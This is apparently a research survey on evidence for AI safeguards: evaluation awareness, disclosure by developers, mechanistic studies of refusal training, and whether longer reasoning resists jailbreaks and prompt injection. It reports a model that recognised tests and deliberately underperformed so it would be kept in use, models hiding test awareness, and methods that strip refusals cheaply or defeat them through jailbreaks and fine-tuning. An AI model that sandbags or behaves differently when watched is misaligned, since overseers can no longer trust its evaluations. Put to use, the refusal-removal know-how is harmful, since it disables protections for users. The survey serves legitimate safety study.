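The survey gives four reasons why testing behaviour is not enough, even when explanations are hard to find. Test questions can leak into the training data, and models often reach top scores before they have the broader ability the test is meant to measure. A model can also do well by using shortcuts. It may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Finally, test results do not show developers which part of a model to change to remove one ability and keep the rest.

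A model's ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, is sometimes visible in its chain of thought. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from June 2026, describes tests of Meta's model Muse Spark by the evaluation organisation Apollo. Of the models Apollo had seen, Muse Spark most often mentioned that it was being tested. It named Apollo, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would keep it in use.

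A model can also notice a test without writing anything about it, and evidence from inside the model has been especially useful for detecting this. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's analysis of internal activations found that the model considered whether it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

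*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different measure that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's evaluation awareness to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

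cheema's objection is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model notices a fraction a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at rate b whenever it does not notice, as in real use. The tests will then show a rate of (1 − a)b, so the real rate is the measured one divided by 1 − a. If a is 43%, the real rate is about 1.75 times the measured one. If a is 99%, it is 100 times as high. An average of 43% could include some scenarios that the model almost always recognises. The error could also go the other way, if a model behaves worse in tests because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

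Researchers can measure how a model's internal representation of being tested affects its behaviour by weakening that representation and running the tests again. If the behaviour stays the same, the original results become more credible. Anthropic's April card includes such an experiment, so the company already had a way to estimate the effect when it assessed Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic uses evidence about a model's internals when it assesses the model for release. This evidence has most clearly affected how far the company trusts its own tests. cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety. There is no clear sign that internal evidence has stopped or delayed a release. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", it cited a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations,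 which are behavioural evidence.

### Who can look inside

Outside researchers can look for mechanisms only if they have a model's weights, or at least a way to read and change its activations. With most leading models, they can only send inputs and read the outputs. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update these models without announcing it, so researchers can't confirm that a behaviour they found is still there.

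Outsiders may not know which safeguards they are testing. Simula reports that Anthropic added a measure to Mythos 5 that lowers its performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A researcher who gets a poor answer on such a task can't easily tell whether it reflects the model's ability or the safeguard.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what outsiders would need to check different kinds of claim. For one kind, the list includes the evaluation software and the reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning. Developers almost never release either.

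Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone experiment on the model's internals, but their documentation is often no more informative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that safety sections frequently offer general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures testers saw, or the attacks that make the model less safe. Lack of access can't explain the developers' silence, since they all have their own models' weights.

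### What developers gain from an explanation

Behavioural tests take little work, because testers only have to run the model and compare its outputs with a standard. The results are numbers that developers can easily publish and compare with the previous model's. Explaining why a safeguard works takes specialists much longer, and the explanation may not hold for the next model. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 between April and November 2026, so its researchers would have had to recheck any explanation every two or three months.

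People who grade developers do not reward explanations either. Mamirov and colleagues propose a scoring scheme for AI documentation, based partly on the EU AI Act's requirements. It gives 25% of the marks to safety evaluation, 4% to risk mitigations, and none specifically to interpretability, although they had counted interpretability as a category in model cards. They also note that documentation remains largely voluntary, takes staff time, and can reveal a company's methods to competitors.

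Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle of their index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. A developer that writes its own system card can also choose what to emphasise. According to Simula, a British government institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic included this result in its card, but under a headline the reviewers considered reassuring.

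A developer can also release a model without saying exactly what evidence would have stopped the release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's closer decisions about risk thresholds as "a function of vibes". The company collects a lot of data and makes an overall judgement. Mowshowitz thinks most of these judgements are good, but wants to know what result would have led to a different decision on biological risk. As long as an overall judgement is enough, a developer can release a model without knowing why its safeguards work.

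Interpretability researchers also have weak incentives to test their methods. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often accept a method because its results look plausible, without testing it rigorously. A developer who wanted to base a safety claim on published interpretability research would therefore have to do much of the testing themselves.

### Technical limits and choices

Nobody can yet fully explain why a large model refuses a request, and more money alone would not change that. But a tested mechanism requires much less, because identifying one internal cause can be enough. Anthropic already studies the internal causes of destructive actions. Whether it and other developers do the same for their safeguards, and publish the results, depends mainly on their priorities.

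Several other gaps are mostly a matter of choice. A developer can repeat an attack test with a filter switched off, estimate the effect of evaluation awareness, or give outside researchers access to activations. Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. In the index by Wan and colleagues, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. These companies build different products, but technical difficulty can hardly explain such a large difference.

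Choosing tests over explanations may still be reasonable. If nobody has shown that understanding a model makes it safer, a developer with a limited budget can argue that another month of attacks will reveal more faults than a month of interpretability research. This argument is good for failures that tests can find, but much weaker for the cases in which Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis most necessary, such as detecting hidden intentions or showing that a model lacks an ability. For example, Anthropic's system card reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 revealed no long-term strategic deception. Monitoring can only find deception it can recognise, and the same card describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

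## Refusal training

Refusal training starts from a base model that answers most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. After Meta's post-training, none of the chat version's answers were. Google's post-training of Gemma-7B lowered the rate from 85.4% to 2.1%.

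Developers rely on refusal training because of results like these. A hopeful interpretation is that the model has learned to judge requests and refuses the ones it judges to be wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, calls this the natural hypothesis. The results above fit this rationale, but they would fit much shallower changes just as well.

### What the training rewards

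In the first step, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and mix these examples with ordinary requests and helpful answers. For a request x and a target answer y, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the target answer, given the request and the target tokens before it. Suppose the target begins "I cannot" and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 and then "cannot" a probability of 0.2. These two tokens add 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91 to the loss. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, they add 0.16.

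The loss contains nothing about why the model should refuse. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) criticises it as a sparse signal that only rewards the model for making the target refusal more likely.

The second step is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on such comparisons. The language model then writes its own answers, and the algorithm adjusts it to earn higher rewards. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works on the pairs directly:

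loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

The preferred answer is y₊, the rejected one is y₋, and π₀ is the model before this step. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β scales the comparison between the two answers. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to π₀, than the rejected one. If the preferred answer is a refusal, the loss again doesn't depend on why the model refuses.

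### A direction that controls refusal

The best-known attempt to find out what this training changes is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. At each layer and position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they used a separate set of instructions to choose the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

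To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, they removed it from the activations at every layer and token position and gave the models 100 new harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all such requests before, but without the direction, refusals fell sharply and the models wrote harmful answers. To test whether it was sufficient, they added the direction at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

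General damage to the models does not explain the first result. After the researchers permanently removed the direction, most scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores consistently fell. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse.

On the scale used here, the refusal direction is a tested mechanism in these 13 models. It also shows how weak a well-understood safeguard can be, since Arditi and colleagues could disable refusal in a 70-billion-weight model for less than $5 of computing.

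The direction also helped to explain a jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues studied one string of text that, when added to harmful requests, made Qwen 1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, answer them. The string lowered the activations' value along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. The components that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the string present they drew mainly on the added text. This analysis covers only one model and one string. Arditi and colleagues also say they do not know what the direction means. They named it for its effect, and it could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

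### Several directions and a shared core

Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. They found cones of such directions, which are regions where any positive mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal. Removing their directions lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average than removing the original direction, which suggests that the original had included some unrelated information.

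Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that work independently of each other. Two directions can be at right angles and still interact, because removing one at an early layer may change the other's value at a later layer. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the other undisturbed, and still found several that controlled refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice, and of tasks the model cannot do. For most pairs of directions, the cosine of the angle between them was between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. On Gemma 2 9B, removing any one of the 11 directions undid at most 14.1% of refusals of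 harmful requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds undid 81.1%.

Adding the directions had a much more uniform effect. With any of the 11, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, such as whether the refusal mentioned confusion or the law. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the reason and found a small set of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus many specialised ones.

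The experiments show how to increase or decrease refusal, but a safeguard also has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A control that makes the model refuse everything is of little use to a defender.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it. The two signals are clearest at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers a chat system adds, they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse.

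Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause a refusal, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. According to a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

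One reader objected that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal, so the refusal direction may not represent a decision to decline. The researchers replied that the direction may work more shallowly, by making words typical of refusals more likely. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer.

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals helps explain some failures. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. When they retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal changed very little.

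In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked both signals into the answer for three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. While the model processed the prompt, one kind suppressed the refusal signal, another the harmfulness signal, and the third both. Once the model began its answer, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the first two kinds and moderately for the third. The model thus represented the text as harmful while continuing to write it.

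They then trained models so that harmful requests and harmful answers activated both signals together. If jailbreaks work by separating the signals, this training should make them less effective. The attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal also fell. Few safeguards have this much evidence about their mechanism. However, the training also included ordinary refusal examples, so linking the signals may not account for all of the improvement. The attacks were standard ones, not designed to defeat the new training.

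### How much of the mechanism post-training creates

Reblitz-Richardson could trace the origin of refusal in OLMo-3-7B because its developer, Ai2, publishes versions from many stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pre-training and had almost settled by the end of that stage (cosine 0.999 with its final pre-training direction). Supervised fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it there. Post-training built most of the refusal direction, which had only a weak forerunner in the base model (cosine 0.155 with the final version).

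Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping a single "harm" direction affected refusals about as much as swapping the broader moral content, but the model's moral judgements changed more as the swap covered more of that content. In OLMo-3, refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on the model's wider moral knowledge.

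Other models gave different results. Refusals in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to draw on broad moral content, while the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. Joad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused a substantial share of harmful requests, which suggests that post-training strengthens something present in the base model. Both findings could be correct, since a base model might refuse in one way and post-training might add another.

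### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues approached the question through the model's output. They compared the chat and base versions of a model by their probabilities for each next token. If the chat version gives token v at position k the probability Pₖ(v) and the base version gives it Qₖ(v), the Kullback–Leibler divergence at that position is

Dₖ = Σᵥ Pₖ(v) log(Pₖ(v) / Qₖ(v))

The divergence between the chat and base versions is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. Suppose the first token can only be "I" or "Sure". The chat version gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the base version gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If twenty tokens later the chat version's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the base version's are 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is only about 0.02.

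Qi and colleagues measured this divergence at each token of harmful answers that another model had written to their 330 instructions. For both Llama and Gemma, it was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Refusal training had mostly changed how answers begin, which they call shallow safety alignment.

Two experiments show how much a model's safety depends on how its answer begins. Llama-2-7B's chat version began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any safety training. In the other experiment, chat models continued answers that began with harmful text. As this text got longer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

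The training explains why later tokens change so little. People who write example refusals don't normally begin by helping and then change their minds, so the examples rarely show the model how to stop partway. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised only for answers it writes. If it opens 999 out of 1,000 answers with a refusal, only the remaining one can teach it what to do after a different opening.

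Shallow alignment also makes refusals easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues retrained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, six updates to the weights raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the model's predictions for the first few tokens. Limiting how far training could shift those predictions made such retraining less effective. The researchers also trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which improved resistance to several attacks.

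More recent methods produce a different pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent before it decides whether to refuse. The safety-trained version diverges from the one without safety training throughout the assessment, and the divergence peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports high divergence from the base model throughout its safety examples, but very little on general ones.

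Divergence from the base model over more tokens is not in itself evidence of robustness. In *ShallowDefend*, even the version without safety training differs sharply from the base model starting at the first token, because it writes an assessment before it answers. A comparison with the base model therefore mixes changes in format with changes in safety.

### How harmless training removes refusals

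Models can also lose their refusals when nobody is trying to remove them. A company might retrain a chat model on harmless examples from its own business and find that it now answers requests it used to refuse. Adding some safety examples to the new data does not reliably prevent this.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) that stock refusals are outliers among a model's possible answers. The original model assigns them low probability, and they are nearly the same whatever the request. A model can learn such an answer quickly without connecting it to much else it has learned, so later training can easily overwrite it.

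The first evidence is that refusals are repetitive. Among answers to 1,000 harmful instructions, the most common five-word opening accounted for over 20%, compared with about 1% among answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions. Llama-3-8B's chat version began half of its answers to the harmful ones with "I cannot provide information".

They then trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, including for new harmful requests. The gradient, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights, was similarly large for both, at 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence. It was only 7.3 for natural answers written for each request.

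Their remedy, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), replaces stock refusals with answers that explain why the particular request is harmful and suggest an alternative. For preference training, it favours safe and helpful answers that the model produced. The researchers gave six models safety training, then trained them further on harmless instructions and measured the share of harmful answers before and after.

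| Model | Safety training | Usual targets, before → after | NEST, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Examples | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Examples | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Examples | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Preferences | 0.06% → 75.4% | 0.19% → 71.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | Preferences | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |
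| Alpaca-7B | Preferences | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |

In the first three rows, the usual targets were fixed refusals. In the others, they were an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. Mistral looked almost perfectly safe after preference training, but after training on harmless data it gave harmful answers to three-quarters of the requests. Testing the model just before release would not have revealed this.

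Every model is safer after the extra training with NEST than with fixed refusals, but partly because it was already safer before that training. Llama-3-8B lost about 65% of its safe answers during further training with fixed refusals, compared with 39% with NEST. The three models with preference training each lost nearly the same proportion with either method. NEST's results therefore support the outlier account much better for training on examples than for training on preferences.

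Zhang and colleagues are cautious about the cause. NEST answers differ from stock refusals in length, connection to the request and probability under the original model, and the experiments do not separate these effects. The researchers measured probability with perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. Within each experiment, targets with lower perplexity tended to survive further training better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67, but the correlation across all experiments together was only 0.28. The researchers changed the training data and observed the effect on behaviour but did not locate an internal cause, so the outlier account is not yet a tested mechanism.

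The study also tested Qi and colleagues' remedy, which trains models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. With fixed refusals, it raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers right after safety training from 41.9% to 77.4%, but lowered Mistral-7B's from 23.9% to 15.7%. After further training on harmless data, it made little difference to either model. Making refusals deeper may protect against some attacks without helping the refusals survive further training.

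Some developers may still prefer a narrow refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) trains a model toward a single, explicit way of refusing and changes only the probabilities of a small set of safety-related tokens, to leave its other abilities intact. If the outlier account is right, a refusal like this would be especially easy for later training to overwrite.

### Two rationales that met a test

Circuit Breakers, a 2024 training method by Zou and colleagues, came with an account of how it should work inside the model. As Joad and colleagues summarise it, the method trains a model to redirect its representations of harmful content into directions at right angles to the original ones. The idea is attractive because it does not depend on the wording of an attack. A model that is about to produce harmful text has to represent that text, and the redirection should then interrupt the output.

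In their study of twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues ran an adaptive attack against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and reached a success rate of 100%. They group Circuit Breakers with other methods that train models on existing attacks in the expectation that the protection will generalise to new ones. Research on image classifiers had already shown that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against an attacker who adapts.

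The result refutes the claim that the safeguard is robust, but it does not show which part of the rationale was wrong. The attacks may have produced harmful text without triggering the redirection, or the redirection may have happened without stopping the answer. To tell which, researchers would have to measure the model's activations during successful attacks, as Chua and colleagues did for ordinary refusal training. Without such measurements, a developer repairing the method would not know which part to fix.

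The other rationale is that a model may help with harmful requests partly because it is sycophantic, meaning it tends to flatter users and agree with them. If so, making it less sycophantic should make it refuse more of these requests. Wang, Zou and Wu tested this on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (September 2026).

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a feature that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent answers to the same requests. Strengthening it made the models more sycophantic. They then trained the models on sycophantic answers while adding the feature to the activations. Because the feature was already present, training did less to build the behaviour into the weights. When the researchers stopped adding the feature after training, the models were less sycophantic than models fine-tuned on the same answers without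 it.

In the largest model, 35B-A3B, this intervention reduced learned sycophancy by 62.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Refusal of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, or 1.7 percentage points, and adding random features could produce gains just as large. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points, but refusal fell too, by 7.1 points. When the researchers reversed the intervention and made the models more sycophantic, refusal hardly changed.

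The rationale did better in a narrower case, when the researchers repeated the harmful requests with added text that pressed the model to comply. Ordinary sycophancy training had reduced 35B-A3B's refusals of these requests by 27.7 percentage points, and the intervention recovered 26.4 of those points, or about 95%. The other two models also improved. These figures come from selected versions of the models, some trained with revised settings, so they need confirmation.

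Sycophancy may therefore matter when a user applies pressure, but it does not explain why these models answer plain harmful requests. The researchers had good causal evidence that their feature affected sycophancy, but the link from sycophancy to refusal was only plausible until they measured both.

### What the accounts predict

These accounts predict how refusal fails better than when it will succeed. If refusal depends on a few directions, anyone with the weights should be able to remove it with little compute, and publicly available software now does this automatically. If refusal depends on the opening of an answer, a few updates that change the opening should undo it, as Qi and colleagues found. The separation of harm from refusal correctly predicts that a model can still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing.

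Predicting which harmful requests a model will refuse is much harder. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, examined Llama-3.2-3B, whose chat version refuses only about 63% of the harmful requests in their collection. Adding a refusal direction induced refusals 93.8% of the time. But a simple linear model using 75 internal features predicted refusals of harmful requests correctly only 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. A more flexible one might do better.

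The same study found that individual training examples often had their largest effect on features that had little to do with the example's purpose. Leaving out such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. Developers who choose refusal examples by subject may therefore also be teaching the model something else.

Most of this research also uses open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and few experiments go beyond about 70 billion. Even among small models, refusal seems to depend on different information in OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, so a mechanism found in one model may not explain refusals in another.

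## Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can lengthen it by allowing more tokens or asking for more effort. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack, using two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. On many tasks, attacks succeeded less often the longer the models reasoned, although the researchers had not trained them to resist those attacks.

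### What OpenAI observed

The researchers varied how much the models reasoned and changed nothing else about them. Most tasks had a clear rule and a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt, where the attacker tried to make it answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. In another, the model used a web page to answer a question, and the attacker had planted instructions on the page to output a certain word.

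On most of these tasks, the success rate of an attacker with fixed resources fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This happened even in some adaptive tests, including one in which an automated attacker learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts. In a few cases, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because the model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction, such as multiplying by 7.

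Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 22.6 at the highest, and between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three levels in between. Each average covers only 20 successes. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an average of 16 has a standard error of about 3.5, so the differences among the middle levels could be due to chance. When the researchers replayed successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

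Results for harmful requests depended on the test. In a static test with 35 known jailbreaks and 60 forbidden requests, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. Against the automated attacker, more reasoning made little difference, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The attacker usually removed the obvious harmful intent from a request, so OpenAI's rules might allow the answer, but the grader still compared it with the original request. Even human graders often disagree about such answers. If this explanation is right, the test is weak evidence for or against robustness.

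More reasoning helped only modestly against altered images. Attackers could also sometimes make the models reason less, and this worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

Zaremba and colleagues say they "speculate" about the reasons for these exceptions. To explain the gains, they compare the model to a judge, who applies a clear law more reliably when given time to think. They also list what a model needs in order to respond safely under attack. It must be able to tell instructions from other text, and there must be rules that it knows and can apply to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments bear only on the last of these requirements. Because they changed only the amount of reasoning, they have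 good evidence that the amount made a difference, but not of what in the reasoning caused that difference.

### Deliberative alignment

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) had given a reason to expect such gains. It attributes many safety failures to two features of ordinary training. Models have no time to work through a borderline request before responding. They also have to infer the developer's rules from labelled examples, because nobody shows them the rules.

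Deliberative alignment is a training method meant to fix both problems. Developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then give it requests together with the relevant safety rules and collect its chains of thought and answers, which refer to those rules. A reward model with access to the rules filters these examples. Next, the developers delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the filtered examples, so it learns to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

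In OpenAI's main example, o1 receives a disguised request for help with hiding payments from the police. In its chain of thought, o1 works out what the user wants, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and concludes that it must refuse. In tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also better at answering harmless requests.

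These results fit the rationale, but the four models differ in many ways besides whether they reason about rules. A chain of thought that cites a rule also doesn't show that the rule determined the answer.

Smaller models can learn this style of reasoning and still behave unsafely. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had received an unsafe answer, the model gave a safe one more than half the time. Its activations for unsafe answers tended to be closer to those of the same model before this training.

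Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose among the eight answers. Picking the answer whose activations differed most from those of the original model reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while picking at random changed it by less than 3%. Scores fell by 7.6% on tests of mathematics and 11.4% on tests of general knowledge. They interpret the unsafe answers as leftovers from the original model. Their evidence is correlational, because they selected among finished answers and did not alter the activations.

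### Stated rules and visible reasoning

OpenAI's result also holds for some open models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from 35% with the smallest. It also kept a secret key from the user about 80% of the time, up from 60%. But longer reasoning did not make the models refuse harmful requests more often. For example, Qwen3-8B refused around 70% with every budget.

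Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the prompts, which told the models what to protect or which instructions to ignore. Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to notice and apply such a rule. Wu and colleagues suggest that results on harmful requests did not improve partly because those requests are more ambiguous. Researchers could test whether the gains depend on the rule by deleting it from the prompt.

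The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the answer. They counted a failure whenever the chain of thought contained harmful content, such as the secret key. By this measure, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

They had predicted this with the same arithmetic as for an attacker's repeated attempts, since every extra token is another chance for harmful content to appear. If each token has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, whatever came before it, harmful content has at least about a 1% chance of appearing within 100 tokens and an 80% chance within 16,000. The model may still leave the harmful content out of its answer, so the same model can show both trends.

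Which trend matters depends on what the attacker wants. A key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the answer omits it. A planted instruction that the model only mentions in its reasoning may do no harm, but a model that can use tools while it reasons might act on the instruction before it answers. Anyone who bases a safety claim on longer reasoning therefore has to state whether attackers can see the reasoning and what the model can do before it finishes. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct it.

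### The RICH hypothesis

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why reasoning had done so little against a set of altered images. The images fooled OpenAI's model 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) predicts that extra computation protects a model more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. Reasoning helps a model follow a protective instruction, but the model can't apply that instruction to an input it can't make sense of.

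Researchers tested three related models that take images and text. One had no training on attacked images, one had some and one had a lot. An attacker with full access to each model altered an image to make the model produce an insult, and in some tests the researchers added an instruction to disregard text in the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult. The instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most training on attacked images and barely changed it for the model with some (7.0 and 7.2). The model with no such training produced the insult despite the instruction.

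In a further experiment, they took a reasoning model that had gained little from longer reasoning and retrained its image-processing part on attacked images. Longer reasoning then helped it considerably more. When they weakened the attacks, which brought the images closer to ordinary training data, less robust models also began to benefit from longer reasoning. Both interventions had the predicted effect, which is much better support than a rationale usually has. However, training on attacked images may change more than how familiar they are to the model.

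RICH is harder to test for text, because there is no agreed way to measure how close a new jailbreak is to a model's training data, and developers rarely publish those data. If RICH does hold for text, it would weaken safety claims, because reasoning would help least against unfamiliar attacks, which developers also can't test in advance.

### Harmful purposes that a model has to infer

Longer reasoning can help with harmful requests if the model would otherwise miss the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on requests whose harmful purpose was either stated outright or only implied by information in a long text. The models almost always responded safely when the purpose was stated, but on average only 40% to 60% of the time when they had to infer it.

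More reasoning recovered much of the loss. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of safe responses rose from 7% at low effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. The model failed to recognise the purpose as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort, compared with 13.0% at high effort. In another 10.0% of cases at high effort, it gave a warning but complied.

This pattern fits OpenAI's rationale, since the extra reasoning seems to help the model notice what it would otherwise miss. Fu and colleagues note that their analysis of the reasoning is observational, so better recognition may not be the only cause. More effort might also make the model more cautious in general. Researchers could check this by measuring how often it refuses harmless requests at each level of effort.

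### When reasoning undoes a refusal

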